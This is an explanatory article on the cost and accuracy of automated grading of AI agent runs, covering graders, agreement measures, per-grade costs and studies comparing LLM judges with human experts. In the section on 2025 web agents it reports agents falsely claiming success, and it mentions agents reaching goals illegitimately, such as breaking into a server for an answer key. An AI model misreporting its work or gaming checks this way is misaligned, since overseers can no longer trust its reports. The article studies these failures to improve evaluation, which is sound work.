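# Cost and accuracy in the automated grading of AI agent behaviour

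## What is graded, who grades it and how accuracy is measured

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a whole desktop, to work through a task in many steps. Developers run agents on large sets of tasks to compare models, to train them and to find out how they misbehave. For each run, a grader must decide whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it behaved properly along the way. A person can do this by reviewing the record of the run, which may hold hundreds of screenshots. Automated grading gives that work to a program or another language model. This is much cheaper, but some of the verdicts are wrong. Anyone who relies on them needs to know which errors to expect and how often.

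### One run

In one of the 1,000 desktop tasks described in *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the agent opens a workbook of monthly sales and adds two bold headers, Commission Rate and Commission Amount. It then writes a nested IF formula that sets the rate at 10% for sales above 20,000, 8% for sales from 10,000 to 20,000 and 5% for lower sales, and computes the commission for all 20 records. It also builds a summary sheet with total sales, total commission and the average rate, and saves the file.

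The trajectory is the full record of such a run. It consists of the instructions, the agent's actions, the resulting screenshots or tool outputs, and the final answer. A grader is anything that assigns a verdict or a score to the trajectory. For the commission task, the grader is a program with a rubric, a list of separately checkable criteria. It checks whether cells D1 and E1 hold the expected bold headers, whether D2 contains an IF formula with the right result, whether sample rows from the low, middle and high tiers are correct, and whether the summary sheet exists. The agent's reward is the share of checks that pass, and the run counts as a success only if all of them pass.

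The screenshots alone would be unreliable here. In another spreadsheet run from the same collection, the agent typed "alpha beta" into one cell when the task required the two words in adjacent cells. The sheet looks about right on screen, but a program that reads the workbook detects the mistake immediately.

### Outcome and process

Outcome grading assesses whether the agent reached the goal. It should be based on the state of the world rather than the agent's account of it. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Process grading assesses how the agent went about the task.

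Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a grader for web tasks that reports both outcome and process. The outcome label is a yes-or-no judgement of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score is the share of available rubric points the agent earned, counting only the criteria that turned out to apply. The two can differ when something outside the agent's control blocks the task. If a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep programs out) blocks the booking site and the agent reports this clearly, it earns full process marks but fails on outcome because the user still has no table. The reverse can happen when an agent reaches the goal by a wasteful route, as Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, which scores aspects of process such as plan quality, tool calling, logical consistency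 and efficiency separately.

One reason to grade process is that the outcome of a long task gives little information about how the agent did. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSWorld-Pro* that an agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth both get zero if neither produces the final file. They also worry about agents that reach the right end state by illegitimate means, such as breaking into a server to get the answer key. Anthropic, by contrast, advises evaluators to grade what the agent produced and not the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody foresaw. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic objects to tests that demand a fixed sequence of tool calls, and a list of subgoals is less strict than that. Such a list still assumes a route, though, and Wang and colleagues kept only tasks whose subgoals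 have to be completed in order.

### The graders

**A programmatic check** reads the end state, such as a file, a database record or a web address. It gives the same answer every time and can read data that no screenshot shows, but it cannot judge what the software does not expose. Wei and colleagues set aside 17 tasks for this reason, some of which required judging questions like "does this arrow visually connect those two boxes?" Checks also have bugs. In a photo-editing task, one of their programs looked for image tags in the wrong database file, so it marked four of ten criteria as failed on a run that had met all ten.

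**A single LLM judge** is a language model that receives the instruction and the trajectory in one prompt and returns a verdict. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that are agents, also includes a prompt that asks a single LLM judge to analyse the run and then answer TRUE or FALSE. This kind of judge can grade tasks that have many acceptable results, and can assess tone or clarity. However, it has only what is in the prompt, so when the decisive line has scrolled off the terminal, it has to infer what is missing. Even when the evidence is complete, an error may be easy to miss. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) shows a 115-step design run in which the instruction called for a triangle but the recording contains a pentagon. The later recolouring and export follow the instruction exactly, so the run looks finished and correct.

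**A judge with tools** can search the log, open the screenshots it selects and run code. In principle this suits the pentagon case well, but the judge also has to decide where to look, and Lù and colleagues found that tools helped some models and made others worse.

**A panel** combines several judges, or several runs of one judge, usually by majority vote. It can also consist of specialists, one for each aspect of the agent's run, a design that Jia and colleagues prefer. Voting removes errors that the members make independently, but not errors that arise because they all lack the same fact or share a misreading.

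**A trained annotator** is a person with written guidelines and practice on the task. Wang and colleagues recruited graduates with at least six months of experience annotating computer-use agents, tested their English and Linux skills, and had them grade two sample tasks against reference answers. An experienced reviewer then labelled each task before seeing the annotator's labels. Trained annotators can notice problems missing from the rubric, but they can also overlook a detail in several hundred screenshots.

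**A domain expert** knows the work the agent is doing. In the commission task, an accountant might ask whether "average commission rate" means the mean of the 20 rates or total commission divided by total sales. The two figures generally differ, and the right one depends on what the firm uses it for, which a grader can't determine from the trajectory. The same accountant may not be able to judge whether a shell command was risky.

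### One hundred runs

Researchers measure a grader's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with reference verdicts on the same runs. In a hypothetical example, an expert and an LLM judge both grade 100 runs of an agent that succeeds half the time.

| | Expert: success | Expert: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 46 | 6 | 52 |
| Judge: fail | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The six failed runs that the judge passed are false positives. The four successful runs that it failed are false negatives. The usual measures all follow from these four counts:

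- Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match: (46 + 44) / 100 = 0.90.
- Precision, the share of passed runs that really succeeded: 46 / 52 = 0.88.
- Recall, the share of successful runs that the judge passed: 46 / 50 = 0.92.
- False positive rate, the share of failed runs that the judge passed: 6 / 50 = 0.12.
- False negative rate, which is one minus recall: 4 / 50 = 0.08.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: (2 × 46) / (2 × 46 + 6 + 4) = 0.90. With failure as the class of interest it is (2 × 44) / (2 × 44 + 6 + 4) = 0.90. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, again 0.90.

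Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond chance. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two graders' verdicts were unrelated. The judge passes 52% of runs and the expert 50%, so by chance they would both pass 0.52 × 0.50 = 0.26 of the runs and both fail 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.24. Adding these gives p_e = 0.50. The observed agreement is 0.90, so κ = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

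On a harder set of tasks, the agent might succeed only 10 times in 100 while the judge makes the same number of errors of each kind as before.

| | Expert: success | Expert: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Judge: fail | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Chance agreement is now 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.804, which gives κ = 0.096 / 0.196 = 0.49.

| Measure | 50 of 100 succeed | 10 of 100 succeed |
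|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.49 |

Accuracy is still 0.90, but half of the runs the judge passes are now failures. A judge that failed every run without reading it would also have an accuracy of 0.90 here, with a kappa of zero.

On one set of web runs, Rosset and colleagues found that two human annotators agreed on the outcome 79.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. The team's automated grader agreed with the human majority almost as often, 79% of the time, but with a kappa of 0.39. The kappas differ because chance agreement, calculated from the kappa formula, was about 53% between the annotators and 66% between the grader and the human majority.

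Kappa falls when one label dominates, even if the grader has not changed. If the judge from the first table graded the hard tasks with the same recall (0.92) and false positive rate (0.12), its kappa would drop from 0.80 to about 0.55. *AdversaBench* (2026), a study of automated attacks on language models, traces this paradox to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns chatbots and users with psychosis, prefers kappa to F1 because kappa copes better with imbalance. But *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) rejects kappa, F1, accuracy and macro-F1 because all four shift with the share of positives. It recommends balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and the share of failed runs that the grader correctly fails. For this judge, balanced accuracy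 is 0.90 on either set of tasks. Publishing the four counts is probably safest, because readers can compute any of these measures from them.

### Human agreement and truth

In all of this, the expert's verdict was treated as the truth. This convention makes sense because the LLM judge replaces a person, and whether a reasonable user would be satisfied is a question about people. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, set the pattern when they reported that GPT-4 matched human preferences between chatbot answers over 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, have since calculated that 85% agreement on the MT-Bench questions corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The lower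 value is probably due in part to ties, which the 85% figure leaves out.

An automated grader that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other could replace one of them, but they may all be wrong. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the automated grader's reasoning, the annotators changed about one outcome verdict in six, and 31 of the 34 changes went from success to failure. One annotator admitted crediting an agent for listing services that a parcel shop would normally offer, though no screenshot showed them. Some annotators may have simply deferred to the grader, so not every change is necessarily a corrected mistake. Still, the changes suggest that people who read long trajectories tend to grade too generously.

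Grading scripts can't be treated as ground truth either. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that the scripts of five benchmarks had failed, and judged 23 of those verdicts (15.3%) wrong. The script had rejected a valid solution in 16 cases, and the task itself was broken in the other seven. One of the broken tasks was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The researchers looked only at failed runs, so they did not estimate how often the scripts pass runs that should fail.

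Researchers can sometimes construct examples so that the correct grade is known in advance. Lù and colleagues had people record demonstrations of two closely related instructions and then swapped the recordings, so that each shows competent work on the wrong request. Reviewers agreed that all 850 of these swapped recordings were failures. But of 850 demonstrations by people who were trying to follow the instruction, the team dropped 327 because reviewers had doubts that the team could not resolve.

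### Single verdicts and averages

How much an error matters depends on what the verdicts are used for. If a developer keeps only successful runs as training data, every false positive enters the training set, so each verdict has to be right. Often, though, people want an average, such as the agent's success rate, and then errors in opposite directions cancel. The judge in the first table gets ten runs wrong but passes 52 where 50 succeeded, so its estimate of the success rate is off by two points. A judge with ten errors in each direction would estimate the success rate exactly, despite an accuracy of only 0.80. A judge with six errors, all false positives, would have an accuracy of 0.94 but overestimate the success rate by six points.

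A judge's errors may not cancel out, because their balance depends on the true success rate. According to Collot and colleagues, if x is the true rate, the measured rate is recall × x + false positive rate × (1 − x). With the first judge's error rates, a true 50% is measured as 52%, but a true 10% is measured as 20%. Grading more runs reduces the noise but not the bias. Differences between agents also shrink to 0.80 of their true size (recall minus the false positive rate), so two agents ten points apart appear eight points apart.

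The best judge for one purpose may therefore be the wrong one for another. In an example from Collot and colleagues, two judges look for safety violations in 1,000 model responses, 83 of which contain one. Judge A catches 63 and wrongly flags 133 other responses, while Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. B has higher accuracy and precision, and its total of 116 flags is closer to 83 than A's 196. Collot and colleagues nevertheless choose A, because it preserves 61% of a true difference in violation rates between models, while B preserves only 49%. That choice seems right for comparing models, but B would be better for estimating a single model's violation rate without a way to correct for the judge's errors.

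Even for comparisons, the argument holds only if the judge has the same error rates on every agent. If one agent writes more convincing final messages, or fails in ways that are less visible on the screen, the judge will have a higher false positive rate on that agent than on the other, and may rank the two in the wrong order.

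## What one grade costs

The saving from using an automated judge instead of an expert depends on how long the trajectory is, how many times the judge reads it and what the expert earns. It also depends on the number of runs, because the upfront cost of writing the rubric and checking the judge is spread across them.

### The price of one more grade

Model providers charge by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. Input, which the model reads, and output, which it writes, have separate prices. For an LLM judge, then,

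cost per run = calls per run × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

where the token counts are averages per call. For a person,

cost per run = hours × hourly rate + cost of review.

*AutoEval* (2025) is a system for grading agents that operate phones. Its judge used an average of eight rounds per run, at about $0.0028 a round, so grading a run cost $0.0224.

Trajectories are much longer than verdicts, so input usually makes up most of the bill. But output costs more per token, six times as much for GPT-5.5 at the prices in *PremiseCheck* (2026). Output also includes the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so a one-word verdict can incur charges for thousands of tokens. Caching can reduce the cost of input. On OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* price page, input that repeats the beginning of an earlier prompt costs a tenth of the normal rate. The input price doubles for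 any request over 272,000 tokens, a limit that a long trajectory sent in a single call may exceed.

Judges that use tools may also incur fees that the formula leaves out. In *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (2025), web searches accounted for $20.91 of a $29.75 bill.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) notes that a judge may score the same answer differently each time, so practitioners often query it several times and average the scores. For a single prompt and response, the paper uses illustrative prices of $5 for a human judgement and $0.01 for an LLM judgement. Ten queries would raise the LLM cost to $0.10, and a panel of ten similar judges would cost the same. Where the provider allows it, getting several scores from one call is cheaper. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) counts the input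 once per call and multiplies only the output.

### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, shows how these terms add up on a large task. Agents had to write code from scratch to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Each paper has a tree-shaped rubric whose leaves are single pass-or-fail requirements, and each branch gets the weighted average of the scores below it. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves, or about 416 per paper.

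The judge grades every leaf separately. If the submission is too long for one prompt, the judge first ranks the files by relevance to that leaf. It then reads the paper, the requirement and the top-ranked files, and gives a verdict with reasons. A second model extracts the score. Because the judge reads the paper again for every leaf, grading one submission took about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, or roughly 120,000 in and 4,800 out per leaf. With o3-mini, a small reasoning model of the time, this cost $66, or $0.16 per leaf.

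Expert graders needed tens of hours per paper. For their cost comparison, Starace and colleagues assumed 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200. This estimate is probably too low. It allows 1.7 minutes for each of 416 rubric leaves, but the rubric writers aimed only to make each leaf checkable by an expert in under 15 minutes.

The team built JudgeEval to measure how accurate the cheaper grades were. It is a test set of five partial replications, four of papers in the benchmark and one of a paper from the development set. Some are new code and others are altered versions of the original authors' code. The team graded each replication by hand against its rubric and treated those grades as correct. The scores below are averages across papers.

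| Judge | Cost per submission | F1 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | $0 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

GPT-4o cost nearly twice as much as o3-mini and did worse. o1 cost over twelve times as much as o3-mini and scored 0.01 higher, too small a difference to establish with five papers. The sample is smaller than the number of leaves suggests, because leaves from one submission share the same code, and a judge that misreads a repository may make dozens of related errors. Where two experts would disagree about a leaf, the judge can be marked wrong for a grade that one of them would give. Submissions written by agents may also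 fail in ways that these five do not.

PaperBench tests two ways to reduce the cost of grading. A lighter version of the benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, drops the requirements about running the code and matching the results, which lowers the cost to about $10. The remaining requirements, which cover the code itself, are the ones o3-mini grades least accurately, with an F1 of 0.72, against 0.82 for execution and 0.94 for results. The other approach merges the lower branches of the rubric, so the judge gives one score to each group of requirements. On one submission this cut the cost tenfold and barely changed the overall score, but the paper also reports cases where it worked badly.

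### Naming the item

The o3-mini judge costs $0.16 per leaf, $66 per submission, or $1,320 for one attempt at all 20 papers. A cost per item is therefore meaningless unless the item is specified, and the same applies to comparisons between graders.

*Autorubric* (2026) reports a cost of $130.06 for 5,586 verdicts, each on a single criterion. Two judges graded research reports that three AI systems had written on 65 questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives costs for grading short texts, including chemistry answers graded by GPT-5.6 Luna. Dividing these costs by the number of items gives the following.

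| Source | Smaller item | Larger item |
|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues | $0.16 per rubric leaf | $66 per submission |
| *Autorubric* | $0.023 per criterion | $0.33 per report, for one judge |
| *AutoEval* | $0.0028 per judging round | $0.0224 per phone task |
| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | $0.0003 per criterion | $0.0024 per chemistry answer |

A PaperBench leaf costs about seven times as much to grade as a criterion for a research report. A whole submission costs about 200 times as much as a report, mostly because the average submission has 416 leaves and the average report has 14 criteria.

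Human grading times vary just as widely. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people needed just under a minute to judge a chat response, and about six minutes if they also had to explain their reasoning. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), experienced data scientists checked errors that LLM judges had flagged in agent runs, which took about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 for a data-science run. They did not have to search for errors the judges had missed, which would have taken longer.

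Pisupati and colleagues also cite about two hours to annotate a run on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks. That figure comes from TRAIL, a collection of agent traces with labelled errors, and is the combined time of five people. According to *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), one annotator spends 40 minutes on a SWE-bench trace, and four reviews of 20 minutes each follow. At the high end, Wang and colleagues' annotators needed 5 to 20 hours per task to label every step of long desktop runs.

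### What the expert earns

The hourly rate for human graders is the least reliable number in most cost comparisons, because researchers tend to assume it. In an early example, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) assumed a minimum wage of $15 an hour for the 86.5 hours three people spent grading the work of coding agents, for a total of $1,297.50. Its automated judge cost $30.58, or 2.4% as much. At $100 an hour, the human grading would have cost $8,650, and the judge would have cost 0.35% as much.

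Reported pay is lower than any of these assumed rates, but it comes from less specialised work. *TRACER* (2026) paid 50 RMB (roughly $7) an hour to trained annotators with about a year's experience. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), crowd workers who compared answers about videos earned an average of $8.23 an hour. Neither rate is a good guide to what a machine-learning researcher would charge to check a replication. Pay also excludes the vendor's margin and the cost of managing the work.

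The next table shows what the reported times would cost at two assumed rates, $20 (the rate Ma and colleagues use) and $100. It includes Who&When, a set of failed multi-agent runs in which three experts identified the decisive error, and *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), in which experts compared pairs of evaluation plans and the code that implements them.

| Task | Person-time per item | At $20 an hour | At $100 an hour |
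|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a chat response | 57 seconds | $0.32 | $1.58 |
| Check flagged errors, customer service | 20 minutes | $6.67 | $33 |
| Find the decisive error (Who&When) | 27.5 minutes | $9.17 | $46 |
| Compare two evaluation plans and their code | 68 minutes | $23 | $113 |
| Label errors in an agent trace (TRAIL) | 115 minutes | $38 | $192 |
| Grade a PaperBench submission | 12 hours (assumed) | $240 | $1,200 |

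For comparison, Ma and colleagues cite an average of $1.80 per trace for an o1 judge that labelled failures in MAST, another collection of multi-agent runs. The range was $0.37 to $4.14.

### Set-up costs and break-even

Some costs come before the first grade. Each PaperBench rubric took many tens of hours. Two research engineers drafted it, colleagues reviewed it over several rounds, and one of the paper's original authors checked it. Developers also have to build the judge and collect human labels to validate it. These costs spread over different numbers of runs:

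average cost per run = c + R / m + J / N

Here c is the cost of one more grade, R is the cost of a rubric for one task, m is the number of runs per task, J is the cost of building and validating the judge, and N is the total number of runs. Running more agents on the same tasks spreads both R and J over more grades, but adding new tasks spreads only J. For example, in Silent Failures, a dataset described by Ma and colleagues, an expert defined the expected behaviour once for each of 637 prompts, and the labels then carried over to 5,169 traces, about eight per prompt. In MAADBench itself, the program that generates each task also generates the right answers, so labelling one more trace costs almost nothing.

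The break-even volume is the number of runs at which the judge has paid for its own set-up:

N* = J / (human cost per run − judge cost per run)

The rubric drops out if human graders would need it too, as they did for JudgeEval. A worked example for PaperBench needs some assumptions, and apart from the $66 judge these are all illustrative:

- everyone earns $100 an hour
- an expert takes 12 hours to grade a submission ($1,200)
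- a rubric takes 40 hours ($4,000)
- building the judge takes 80 hours ($8,000)
- validation requires five hand-graded submissions ($6,000)

J is then $14,000 and each automated grade saves $1,134, so N* = 14,000 / 1,134 = 12.3, and the judge pays for itself with the 13th submission. The wage has little effect on this because a higher wage raises both the set-up cost and the saving. At $20 an hour, the break-even is the 17th submission. If experts could grade well without a rubric, the savings would also have to cover the cost of all 20 rubrics, which would take 83 submissions, or just over four per paper.

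With the original assumptions, and a rubric for both kinds of grader, the average costs are:

| Runs per paper | Total runs | Judge, cost per run | Expert, cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $4,766 | $5,200 |
| 3 | 60 | $1,633 | $2,533 |
| 30 | 600 | $223 | $1,333 |
| 300 | 6,000 | $82 | $1,213 |

At three runs per paper, the rubric accounts for $1,333 of the judge's $1,633, so a cheaper model would make almost no difference. Starace and colleagues conducted 646 runs for their results, enough for the choice of grader to matter a great deal.

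An automated judge must grade more trajectories to break even when its validation is more thorough or human grading is quicker. The gold labels for *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, took roughly 800 hours. Three people labelled each trajectory, two senior reviewers settled disagreements, and the team rechecked the hardest cases. At an assumed $20 an hour, this work cost $16,000. If a human grade costs $38, as for TRAIL, and a judge's costs $1.80, as for MAST, the judge would recover that sum after about 440 trajectories. Few developers would need to pay it alone, though, because many judges can be validated on the same public set of labels.

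Estimates of set-up costs can also be far too low. For the 850 recorded demonstrations in *AgentHorizon*, the original estimate was 1,960 hours of vendor time, but the final figure was 6,077.5 because calibration led to extra rounds of review. That is 7.15 hours per recording, including 3.15 for review.

A developer can reuse hand-made labels to test a new judge. Doing so on the five JudgeEval submissions would cost about $330 at o3-mini's rate, far less than grading five more submissions by hand. But Ma and colleagues argue that traces become outdated as new models replace the ones that produced them, because the new models fail in different ways. A developer who changes agents may therefore have to pay for some of the validation again.

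### Grading as a share of the evaluation

Running the agent often costs more than grading it. A 12-hour PaperBench run with o1 as the agent cost about $400 in model fees, and grading it with o3-mini cost $66, or 14% of the combined $466. Halving the price of grading would have saved only 7% of the total. Grading would have been about two thirds of the total with o1 as the judge, and three quarters with the hypothetical $1,200 expert. These shares would be somewhat lower if they the included cost of the graphics processor that each agent used.

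The proportion was similar in *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams in which models write legal opinions but do not act as agents. Its projected costs are $99 for generating the opinions, $32 for judging them and $25 for a separate test of reciting statutes, so judging makes up 21% of the total. Judging's share rises whenever developers grade the same runs again, for instance after revising a rubric.

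### Judge prices since PaperBench

Prices have both risen and fallen since early 2025. The table shows what PaperBench's 50 million input and 2 million output tokens would cost at later list prices.

| Model | Date of price | Input, per million | Output, per million | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | December 2025 | $1.25 | $10.00 | $82.50 |
| GPT-5-mini | December 2025 | $0.25 | $2.00 | $16.50 |
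| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | $2.50 | $15.00 | $155.00 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | April 2026 | $0.75 | $4.50 | $46.50 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | April 2026 | $0.20 | $1.25 | $12.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | $2.00 | $12.00 | $124.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | $0.20 | $1.20 | $12.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | October 2026 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $310.00 |

GPT-5.5 costs four times as much per input token as GPT-5 did, and the price of the "mini" models tripled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. At the cheap end, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that Luna's price fell by roughly 80% in July. Before the cut, the same tokens would have cost about $62, close to what o3-mini cost in 2025. Caching could lower the current $12.40 further, because PaperBench's prompts put the paper near the beginning and repeat it for each leaf. If half of the input came from the cache, the cost would be about $7.90.

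These prices are for a fixed number of tokens, but models differ in how much they reason before answering. The prices also don't show whether a $12 judge would match o3-mini's F1 of 0.83.

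## How closely automated graders match human experts

Cheap automated grades are useful only if they are close to an expert's. In a large 2025 test, about 30% of the web-agent runs that the best LLM judges marked as successful had failed. Researchers who built benchmarks for phone and tool-calling agents in 2026 chose judges that agreed with people on 86% to 89% of runs, about as often as people agreed with one another. That comparison makes the judges look better than they are, though, and a judge that does well on one agent's runs may do much worse on another's.

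### Web agents in 2025

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four language models. The 351 tasks came from five existing benchmarks and ranged from online shopping to IT-service software. Six experts, all web-agent researchers, reviewed the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning. For each trajectory, they recorded whether the agent had reached the goal, whether it had risked unintended side effects and whether it had repeated actions without making progress. They discussed ambiguous trajectories until they agreed on a label.

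A second annotator labelled the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, and agreed with the first about success on 89.3% of runs. This is the only figure for agreement between humans, so agreement on the other agents and benchmarks is unknown. No kappa is given, but it would be about 0.78 if both annotators passed about 42% of the runs, as the expert labels suggest.

The team tested 12 LLM judges and ranked them by precision, because developers often use a judge to select successful runs as training data. None reached 70% precision. The table shows four of them, along with the benchmarks' own rule-based checks. An accessibility tree is a text listing of the elements on a page.

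| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with the final accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with the final accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% | 75.0% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge design | 52.5% | 82.4% | 64.1% |
| Rule-based checks | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67.1% |

The rules had the opposite fault. They failed 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful, though they were right more often when they passed a run. In one case, the user asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the rules failed the run because they accepted only the park's name by itself.

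Lù and colleagues examined the GPT-4o judge's mistakes and found that it often accepted the agent's own account. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened one in the first row and wrote that this was the right item, and the judge agreed. Another agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge also overlooked parts of the instruction. In one case, a user wanted to buy a box of cereal and the agent only put it in the cart, but the judge described the cereal as purchased.

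### Phones, tools and single steps in 2026

The models in that test are now old, and benchmark designers have since given judges more information. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents on 133 tasks in a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, received every screenshot and action, the agent's final answer and a rubric averaging 8.4 criteria. Four annotators graded 128 runs by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. In 89% of runs, the judge agreed with them on whether the agent had succeeded (kappa 0.77). It agreed with them on 86% of the 1,094 individual criteria (kappa 0.69).

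Each annotator graded different runs, so the study has no figure for agreement between people. Agreement between the annotators and the automated judges varied widely by judge. On the same 128 runs, kappa was 0.79 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.72 for GPT-5 mini, 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.67 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.51 for the full-size GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 wrongly passed only one run but wrongly failed 27.

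The published judge was also less accurate on other agents. It agreed with the human label on 81% of 32 runs by a GPT-5.4 Mini agent (kappa 0.60) and 75% of 32 runs by a Gemini 3 Flash agent (kappa 0.49). These samples are small, and a single annotator labelled each run without the calibration used for the original set. Still, a developer testing a Gemini agent with this judge should not assume a kappa of 0.77.

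*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison with human graders of the three studies. Its agents complete tasks for a simulated user by calling software tools, often using information from photos or screenshots. Three experts in tool-calling agents independently graded the same 100 runs, 20 from each of five agent configurations, without seeing the automated judge's verdicts. They used the judge's instructions, the completion criteria and a state difference, which lists the database entries that the agent created, changed or deleted.

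Pairs of experts agreed on 89.3% of runs on average, with a kappa of 0.78. By majority vote, the experts passed 44 runs and failed 56. The table compares four judges with the majority vote. The error counts and precision are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Failures passed (of 56) | Successes failed (of 44) | Runs passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
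| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.74 | 10 | 3 | 51 | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 0.71 | 2 | 12 | 34 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 9 | 7 | 46 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 2 | 18 | 28 | 93% |

Ma and colleagues chose Claude 4.5 Sonnet as their standard judge. Its instructions address the weakness that Lù and colleagues had found by letting it rely on tool results and the database, but not on the agent's claims about what it did. The judge passed only two of the 56 failed runs.

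Process grading has less evidence behind it. In *ClawTrack*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 score every turn of a run on four dimensions: goal alignment, efficiency, use of information and verification of results. Each task has its own rubric, with about 39 descriptions of good and bad behaviour. To validate the judge, three professionals scored 50 turns from 25 tasks, which gave 200 scores to compare. The judge agreed with their averaged scores at a kappa of 0.85, and the professionals agreed with one another at 0.87.

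These are the highest figures in any of the studies, but they apply to single turns. A run's process score is the average over all its turns, and the team did not compare whole-run scores with human scores. When four judge models scored the same whole runs, the correlation between pairs of judges averaged 0.81, compared with 0.91 between the main judge and the humans on single turns. The score of a whole run may therefore depend more on the choice of judge than the validation suggests.

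### Why agreement varies

The 2026 judges had task-specific criteria, and in *MM-ToolSandBox* they also had tool results and database states. The 2025 judges mostly had a list of actions, the agent's reasoning and the final page, while the experts could consult the web environment itself. The newer judges' extra information probably explains part of the improvement, but they were also stronger models, and no study separates the two effects. Judges don't seem to need state differences when the screen shows everything relevant, since the *iOSWorld* judge did well without them.

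Shared completion criteria also raise agreement when one of them is wrong, because the annotator and the judge then reach the same wrong verdict. *MM-ToolSandBox* gave its experts the judge's instructions so that the study would measure agreement on the same task. The result shows whether the judge applies the rules as people do, but not whether the rules capture what a user would want.

Agreement with human experts depends heavily on what the judge has to assess. Jang and colleagues found no disagreements on 27 criteria about taps and selections, but a disagreement rate of about 15% on criteria about whether the agent reported something correctly. PaperBench's o3-mini judge was likewise much more accurate on results than on code. In *ClawTrack*, kappa was highest for goal alignment (0.87) and lowest for verification (0.83), where it is less clear how much checking is enough.

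Automated judges can agree poorly with humans when the judgement is subjective and the behaviour is rare. Ma and colleagues used a second judge to check whether the simulated user had behaved plausibly. A single annotator found ten failures in 100 runs. The judge flagged 21 runs but was correct on only four, so agreement was 77% but kappa was only 0.14. Lù and colleagues found the same problem with side effects in *AgentRewardBench*. Of the successes that a GPT-4o mini judge reported, 61% to 65% were correct, compared with only 7% of the side effects it reported.

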